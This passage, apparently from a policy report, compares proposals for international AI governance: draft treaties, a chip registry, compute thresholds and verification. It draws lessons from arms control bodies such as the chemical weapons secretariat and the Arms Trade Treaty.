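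*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a similar text on the website of the 2025 superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shares power more widely. It copies the structure of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, with a yearly conference of all members, a technical secretariat and a 15-member council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats on this council, and the other ten seats are filled by election. A simple majority of the council can approve a special inspection, so no single country can block one.

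Under that draft, all members contribute to the regular budget and may also give money voluntarily for capacity-building. The draft mentions test facilities, good practice and joint activities, loosely following the nuclear agency's network of security training centres. This is more than the institute's November 2025 draft offers, but donors could stop funding it, as they can with the biological weapons workshops. Because each member has a vote on the budget, countries that need help could at least press for regular funding.

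### Belfield's agency and chip agreement

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a more gradual route that begins with national regulators. Companies would notify their government before a very large training run. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might have to wait for permission. Regulators could also require independent tests before a company released a model.

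Auditors would receive anonymised reports on how the largest data centres use their chips. In one proposed check, auditors would send a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not respond in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The check would show auditors whether a chip is in use, but not what it is computing.

An International AI Agency would then harmonise the national systems and monitor them. Belfield expects it to grow out of the network of testing institutes, which would start by running joint evaluations. Governments would then agree on safeguards at AI summits and begin monitoring compliance. Finally, the agency would pilot data centre inspections. It would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, combining promotion with policing as the International Atomic Energy Agency does.

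The accompanying Secure Chips Agreement would give every advanced chip a unique number and an entry in a registry. It would then add records of each change of owner and random audits, and later security features in the chips themselves. Only countries that complied with the agency's safeguards could import the most advanced chips, much like the certification scheme modelled on aviation. Belfield thinks this could work because chip production is so concentrated. Each of the goods on the main nuclear export control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

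Belfield's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft, and crossing it leads to closer scrutiny instead of a ban. The threshold would rise over time so that it covered only five to ten companies. At first, few countries would have any such company to supervise. But a country would need an approved regulator before it could import advanced chips, and without help setting one up, it might not get them.

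Belfield's plan depends on the most capable models still needing enormous data centres. Belfield accepts that the case for it would be much weaker if developers found far more efficient methods or could spread training across many sites. Building these institutions may take years or decades, but the first steps require much less agreement than the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues.

### The calls of September 2026 and the dispute over restraint

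In September 2026 the idea gained support from two people who have run international institutions: Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons from 2010 to 2018. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) argued that the world has governed nuclear weapons and infectious diseases and must now do the same for AI.

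That month, the leaders of more than 30 mostly European countries signed a call led by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister. They wanted mandatory tests before companies release frontier models, independent evaluation, common standards and incident reports. They also proposed exploring a new international institution to set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses a capability threshold.

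Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, supports the testing but has doubts about the institution. Too few public bodies can examine a frontier model, so governments may depend on AI companies for the evidence needed to regulate those companies. Komaitis would first build expertise in examining models in many places, then connect it through common standards, as separate organisations do for the internet. A network would give more countries people who can question a company's claims, but it would not by itself give them the right to enter a data centre, which Scher and colleagues' inspectors need.

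The larger dispute is whether rivals would keep to any limit. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the development and release of frontier AI in ways that others can verify and independent auditors can examine. Their *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* holds that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject such agreements in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. They start from the power that AI could give a state, which is why the United States, China and others are investing so much in it.

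Downs and colleagues' model, which compares the gain from cheating with the punishment, helps to explain the disagreement. If the first country to build superintelligence gained lasting dominance, the gain from cheating would be huge and any punishment might come too late. Cheating would bring no gain if superintelligence endangered its owner as much as everyone else, as Scher and colleagues believe. Governments that are unsure which is true would need checks that catch a forbidden training run before it ends.

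The Asia Society Center for China Analysis, in *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, finds that neither of the two leading governments has an institutional structure that combines the ability to evaluate models with authority over national security, knowledge of industrial policy and diplomatic coordination. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, both would have to approve training runs around the world while still building that capacity at home.

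## Which parts carry over to AI and cyber agreements

No existing body does everything a new AI or cyber agreement would need, so the agreement's designers would have to borrow from several. The table compares the main candidates as they stood in late 2026. The last row adds the Arms Trade Treaty (ATT), which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, from rifles to warships.

| Body | Legal basis | Staff | Funding | Who can ask for help | Does it inspect? | What it publishes | Main weakness |
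|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons secretariat | Treaty | Lawyers, trainers and inspectors together | Members' dues | Any member | Yes | Each state's missing laws | Relies on governments to describe their own laws |
| Nuclear agency | Safeguards agreements | Advisers and inspectors in one agency | Dues for inspection, donors for much of the help | Any state with an agreement | Yes | Safeguards conclusions; advisory reports stay with the host | Limited view of undeclared material |
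| Biological weapons unit | Treaty | Four people | Dues, with donors for workshops | Any member | No | Counts of yearly reports | Nobody checks the reports |
| 1540 Committee | Binding UN resolution | Six experts and a UN support unit | UN budget and donors | Any UN member | No | A table of each state's laws | Cannot see whether laws work |
| Aviation agency | Treaty | Small audit staff, lent experts | Dues and help in kind | Any member | Audits regulators | Scores by area | Regulators slip back between audits |
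| Bucharest cybercrime office | Supports a treaty | 47 people | Mostly donors | Members, and many other states | No | Ratings of laws, counts of training | Nobody tracks how police use the training |
| UN cyber norms | Voluntary | UN staff | UN budget and donors | Any UN member | No | Survey answers that states release | No agreed test of compliance |
| AI institutes' network | Voluntary | Each member's own | Each member pays its own | Members, through joint tests | Tests models, mostly by consent | Test methods and results | Cannot demand access |
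| WAICO | Agreement awaiting ratifications | Secretariat planned | Dues and approved donors | Members | No | Nothing yet | Has not started work |
| Draft superintelligence treaty | Proposal | Technical body planned | United States and China | Nobody has the job of helping | Yes | Results go to the two powers | Heavy duties without assistance |
| Arms Trade Treaty secretariat | Treaty | A few officials | Dues, with donors for projects | Members and states preparing to join | No | Reports that states agree to release | Missing reports, falling donations |

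Almost all of these bodies help only governments that ask, and most rely on a state's own account of what it has done. They count events and trainees more carefully than they measure what changed afterwards.

Existing regimes differ most in what happens to a government that ignores them. A bad aviation audit can keep a country's airlines from opening new routes, while a state without a chemical weapons law is sent another questionnaire. An AI agreement that made chip imports depend on having a working regulator would be closer to the aviation system, but the cyber norms have no comparable penalty.

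### Ten years of the Arms Trade Treaty

Many AI and cyber proposals assume that governments will report and donors will pay. The Arms Trade Treaty (ATT), which took effect in December 2014 and has 118 members, shows how reliable that assumption is. Its secretariat's duties include receiving reports, keeping a list of contacts and matching requests for help with offers, but not inspection (ATT Secretariat, 2026).

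Each member has to describe its laws in an initial report, then report its arms imports and exports by 31 May every year. By late August 2026, members had submitted 70 of the 115 annual reports due for 2025, or 61 per cent (Nijs 2026, *Status of Reporting*). The rate at the same stage a year earlier was 64 per cent. It was 72 per cent for 2015, the treaty's first reporting year, but has stayed between 54 and 64 per cent since the 2017 reports. A chart that includes late reports shows a steady fall from 87 per cent to 61 per cent, but this is largely because governments have had ten more years to submit the oldest ones. The rate is higher for initial reports, at 94 of 116, or 81 per cent, although the slide gives 85 per cent.

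Reporting has become less open. Governments kept 8 per cent of the 2015 reports from the public and 30 per cent of the 2025 ones, which leaves about 49 public reports from 115 members. They used the treaty's online reporting tool for 18 per cent of the reports for 2018 and 8 per cent of the latest ones, so a portal may not solve the reporting problem for cyber norms.

The biological weapons treaty, which also has no inspectors, had a similar reporting rate of about 60 per cent in its record year. An AI agreement that relied on unchecked reports would probably have a similar rate. Which states reported would matter more than how many did. A rate of 60 per cent could be enough if every state with large data centres reported, but if one of them did not, even 95 per cent would be too low.

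The treaty's money comes from compulsory dues and a voluntary fund, and the dues have been more dependable. The ATT Secretariat's *ATT Provisional Budget Estimates for the Financial Year 2027* (2026) puts the 2026 budget at $1.28 million. By 18 May, 61 of the 138 states billed still owed money, but they owed only $138,000 altogether, about 11 per cent of the total. Even small debts accumulate over the years, and in the ATT Secretariat's *Final Report* (2026), the members warn that unpaid contributions endanger future meetings. Switzerland also provides offices and services worth about $361,000 a year, under an arrangement that ends in December 2027.

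The voluntary fund pays for national projects, such as drafting laws or setting up a licensing system. According to the ATT Secretariat's *Report on the Work of the ATT Voluntary Trust Fund (VTF)* (2026), 30 states have given $13.7 million since 2016, with more than 60 per cent coming from Japan, Finland and Germany. Contributions are falling, and in 2026 the selection committee provisionally approved 13 of 34 applications. Even approved money can be hard to deliver, since some banks have blocked transfers that mentioned the "arms trade".

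Governments that received grants rated their projects 4.8 out of 5 for relevance, but a ministry that may want another grant has little reason to give a low mark. Their reporting record is a better test. About four in five have sent an initial report and around half have sent annual reports, which is no better than the membership as a whole. This does not prove the grants failed, because some recipients have not joined the treaty and owe no reports, many projects were not about reporting, and the fund tends to help states with weak administrations. The secretariat could learn more by comparing each state's reporting before and after its grant.

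### The seven chemical weapons measures, rewritten for AI

Legal advice looks like the easiest function to copy, and the chemical weapons treaty's seven initial measures offer a way to test this. The following is an illustration, and no government has proposed it. Imagine an agreement under which nobody may train an AI model with more than 10²⁶ operations without a licence. One member has a single large data centre with 20,000 H100 chips. At the speed assumed in the draft superintelligence treaty, they would reach the limit in

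10²⁶ ÷ (20,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 5.05 million seconds,

or about 58 days. The member therefore needs a law even if nobody there has yet trained a large model.

| Chemical weapons measure | What the AI law would do | Does it translate? |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Define "AI chip", "data centre", "operation" and "training run" | In part. The hardware is easy to define, but "training run" has no agreed meaning |
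| Control of chemicals | Limit large groups of chips to lawful uses, and make owners report purchases, sales and moves | Yes. Officials can count chips |
| Prohibitions | Forbid unlicensed training above the limit | In part. It depends on what counts as one run |
| Penalties | Punish unlicensed training and false reports | In part. A false chip count is easier to prove than an illegal run |
| Reach abroad | Cover citizens and companies that train models on foreign chips | In part. The evidence is in another country, and so may be half the team |
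| Power to make regulations | Let a ministry update the limit and the reporting forms | Yes, and more urgently than for chemicals |
| National authority | Name an office to license the data centre and deal with the secretariat | Yes, though the office will need engineers |

Most of the trouble comes from defining a training run. Suppose a company trains a model at the data centre with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, then sells it to a second company, which trains it by the same amount again. The model has now had 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, but neither company has passed the limit. The law could require the two amounts to be added together, but it would then have to specify how far back to count, and whether to include failed attempts or the computing used to produce training data. Prosecutors would need to establish where a run began to prove that it was too large.

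The Chemical Weapons Convention lists specific substances and also regulates chemicals by their intended use, so a factory can hold a poison for a lawful purpose. An AI agreement could likewise regulate models by their intended use or their capabilities. But developers often do not know a general-purpose model's uses in advance, and the results of capability tests still depend heavily on the test method.

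A legal adviser cannot fix a treaty term that the negotiators left vague. Advisers could still start on the three measures that carry over well, because a country can register its chips, give a ministry authority and name an office before anyone agrees on the limit. They should not expect a good model law to be enough, since a lack of expertise was not what held up most of the stalled chemical weapons bills.

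The nearest precedent for cyber norms is the 1540 Committee's matrix. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* credits the matrix with helping states understand what they had to do. The paper recommends linking work on cyber norms to countries' development goals, funding that work, and discussing what should happen to states that ignore the norms. The advice about development fits the record so far, since cybercrime laws, which help police catch fraudsters, have spread faster than chemical weapons laws.

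The case study's most useful warning is that states tend to do what they already care about or what a donor will fund, because the resolution's duties all formally have equal weight and the committee's experts may not tell a state which to tackle first. Advice to staff its contact point first would help a country with five cyber officials more than another checklist of eleven norms. The Center also found that regional coordinators kept some work moving when a single Security Council member could have blocked it. This may be relevant to the UN's new cyber forum, where any state can block a decision. These lessons are suggestions to try out, since they come from one binding resolution and the Center itself works on assistance under it.

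### Objections to verifying AI, and the replies

In October 2026 the political scientist Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru that an IAEA for AI was unlikely because verification was "practically impossible". He cited the secrecy of advanced work, the number of users and the ease of building AI into other systems.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes the case more fully. A country cannot build a nuclear bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium. AI has no such ingredient, because anyone can copy software and knowledge. Chips come closest, but smugglers have moved advanced Nvidia chips into China, and Chinese companies may eventually make their own. Export controls give rivals a reason to look for substitutes, so at best the controls delay them.

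The usual reply is to check hardware instead of software. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. In one of them, Mauricio Baker argues that work on chip-based checks could make verification no harder than what nuclear inspectors have handled before. In another, Girish Sastry and colleagues support controls on chips but concede that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material. They add that the release of a trained model has no close nuclear parallel. Hardware checks could therefore reveal a forbidden training run but could not recall a model that someone had already copied.

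The objection about substitutes is strongest against a scheme that tries to deny chips to unwilling states. A willing state can count the chips on its territory wherever they were made. A state that wants to cheat and has its own chip factory is much harder to deal with, and help with its register would not change that.

Thresholds also become outdated as training becomes more efficient, and national laws can be slow to catch up, as they were with the Novichok agents. Laws that refer to "the current threshold", and thresholds that serve only as a first filter, would ease the problem. But each time the threshold fell, it would cover more companies in more countries, including some that had never needed an inspector. Demand for technical help would therefore rise even after the original members thought the system was finished.

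Some critics stress that companies, not governments, hold the knowledge. Chemical weapons inspectors already visit private plants, so private ownership is a familiar problem, but the gap in expertise is newer. A chemical inspector can analyse a sample without the company's help, whereas an AI inspector may need the developer to explain its own records. Hatz reports proposals for private auditors to handle security and management while public bodies test the most dangerous abilities. That would keep scarce public experts for the work where independence matters most.

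A club of the states that can train frontier models would be quicker to set up than a worldwide system, which may seem wasteful if those states are few. However, two works in Hatz's review describe political drawbacks. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that a club could deepen the divide between countries that have the technology and those that do not. Boudreaux gives the example of the 1946 Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under the control of an international organisation. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers felt vulnerable and saw a common interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. A club might also push data centres into countries outside it, which gives its members a selfish reason to help those countries regulate.

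Commercial secrecy has already helped to defeat the inspection system planned for biological weapons. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, expect governments to accept as much openness on AI as they think the danger justifies. That is plausible, but governments disagree about the danger, so they would probably also disagree about how much openness to accept.

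Inspectors can sometimes check an item without learning how it works. Under START I, a US–Soviet treaty on nuclear missiles, each side kept inspectors at some of the other's sites around the clock. They could examine any vehicle or container large enough to hold an item the treaty limited. Under an AI agreement, inspectors could check for chips at a data centre's gates in the same way, without seeing a company's code. This method would not catch a stolen model, which someone can carry out on a pocket-sized drive.

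### How much the older cases can prove

Wasil and colleagues compared five arrangements: the nuclear agency, the US–Russian START treaties, the chemical weapons secretariat, the biological weapons treaty, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which governments coordinate export controls. They examined the purpose, powers and governance of each, along with a case of suspected cheating. They conclude that verification is essential, that agreements attract members by sharing the benefits of a technology, and that agreements need enough expertise to keep up as the technology changes.

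The five cases support a slightly different lesson, that people other than inspectors can be the first to expose violations. An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme. Inspectors later confirmed the Iranian violations, which still mattered. An AI agreement would likewise need safe ways for a company's employees to report a breach. The cases also cannot show how much difference inspection makes by itself, because there are only five and each had its own politics. Russia, for example, stopped allowing inspections under the New START treaty in 2022, although the system had worked for a decade.

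Hatz defends the nuclear comparison on the modest grounds that most of its uses don't require AI to resemble uranium. It gives researchers a vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence, cautionary examples of failed plans, and a respectable way to discuss ambitious ideas. Hatz selected works that explicitly draw on nuclear history for AI governance, so the review probably under-represents writers who find the comparison useless. Even so, most of the analyses of an "IAEA for AI" in the review stress the model's limits, and many authors would rather combine parts of several institutions. These doubts carry some weight because they come from a group sympathetic to the comparison.

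AI Frontiers proposes dropping the nuclear model and working through standards bodies and existing regulators, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. It argues that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. If that is right, a state gains little by slightly exceeding a compute threshold, so small breaches are less dangerous, but there is also no natural place to set the threshold. The argument would fail if some level of AI gave its owner a lasting lead. AI Frontiers accepts that superintelligence might do this but considers it unproven.

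The disagreement matters less for technical support than for inspection. Aviation auditors, nuclear accountants and chemical weapons lawyers all start with a national office that has legal powers and trained staff, and a government would need such an office under almost any AI agreement.

### Could training spread dangerous skills?

Someone who learns to test whether a model can help with hacking also learns how to get that help from it. A defender who practises breaking into the ministry's own network could use the same skills to break into someone else's. The nuclear studies suggest being most careful with the most sensitive kinds of help, such as help with uranium enrichment.

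The closest AI equivalent to enrichment would be a full set of dangerous test questions, or methods for removing a model's safeguards. Teaching an official to read a chip register, check a licence application or judge a company's test report carries little risk. In cyber defence, courses on backups, software updates and incident response help defenders far more than attackers, but courses on finding and exploiting new flaws are harder to justify. A training body could offer the safer courses to everyone and restrict the rest to vetted staff. Some countries would then depend on others for the most sensitive tests, and they may resent it.

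The counter-argument is that determined attackers can already find tools and instructions elsewhere, so a course teaches them little new, while an untrained ministry remains an easy target. This argument is convincing for common techniques but less so for unpublished ones.

Rivals may also hesitate to teach each other. Jeffrey Ding's study of US nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, which Hatz summarises, found that cooperation on the more complex technologies required close technical work and great trust, because each side risked revealing secrets. States can give simple help to almost any country, but they may help only friendly ones evaluate the newest models.

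Better safety work can encourage risk-taking. In Stafford and colleagues' model of a technology race, investment in safety sometimes increases the danger because it leads competitors to release less mature systems sooner. The model concerns developers, but a minister whose regulator has just been trained might also approve a data centre too quickly.

### Would richer states pay?

Technical support need not be expensive by the standards of the AI industry. The average ATT project had a budget of about $96,000. One project of that size in each of 150 countries would cost $14.4 million, slightly more than the ATT fund has raised in ten years. This is a low estimate, because AI specialists would cost more than most arms licensing staff.

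Donors have paid far more into the ozone fund, because richer countries could not repair the ozone layer on their own. A government worried about unlicensed AI training abroad has a similar reason to fund foreign regulators, but only if it believes companies would move there. Competition for influence may also bring in money, as China's offer of places on training courses suggests, but donors with that motive will choose recipients and subjects that suit their own interests.

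Some proposals would make aid part of the bargain. Under Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", described by Hatz, members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and restrict supplies to countries outside the arrangement. Aid would then be part of what leading states gave in return for others' cooperation, and harder to cut than an ordinary grant. Judging by the ATT's record, dues should pay for at least the lawyers and a core training programme, with donations funding extra projects.

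### Advisers and inspectors: together or apart?

Keeping technical support and inspection in one organisation saves money and lets staff share what they learn. An inspector who finds the same mistake in ten countries' chip registers can ask the trainers to change the course. Advisers can tell inspectors which ministries lack staff, so inspectors can judge whether a late report is suspicious. The risk of exposing confidential information is small for legal advice, because laws are usually public.

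The case for separating assistance from compliance reporting is strongest for practical help inside a government. An official who admits that a register is wrong needs to know who will hear about it. An organisation that has spent three years training a regulator also has a conflict of interest, because it will be reluctant to report that the regulator is incompetent. Separate offices do not remove every such pressure. For example, the cybercrime treaty's committee and training office partly depend on the same donors.

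A body without inspectors faces this problem too. The Stimson Center describes long arguments over whether the 1540 Committee's experts should support states, monitor their progress or evaluate it. India asked early on, "who will monitor the monitors?" The fear of monitoring also weakened the experts' advice, because they ended up without an agreed mandate to approach a state uninvited or recommend priorities.

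For AI, the two functions could share an organisation but have separate staff and a published rule on what advisers must pass on. Suppose the country with 20,000 chips asks for help because 2,000 of them are missing from its register. Those 2,000 chips alone would need about 585 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, so the advisers could give the national authority 30 days to find them before telling the inspectors, with little added risk. If all 20,000 were missing, 30 days would be more than half the time needed for a forbidden run, so the advisers should tell the inspectors at once. The grace period would also have to be shorter if someone could combine the missing chips with others elsewhere or use them to continue training a half-finished model.

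Cyber agreements need a firmer separation between technical help and monitoring. A response team that helps a ministry recover from an attack may see the ministry's passwords, files and security flaws. Few governments would let that team in if it also reported on whether they followed the UN norms. Any body that investigates who was behind an attack should therefore get its evidence from the victim, with the victim's consent, and not from the response team.
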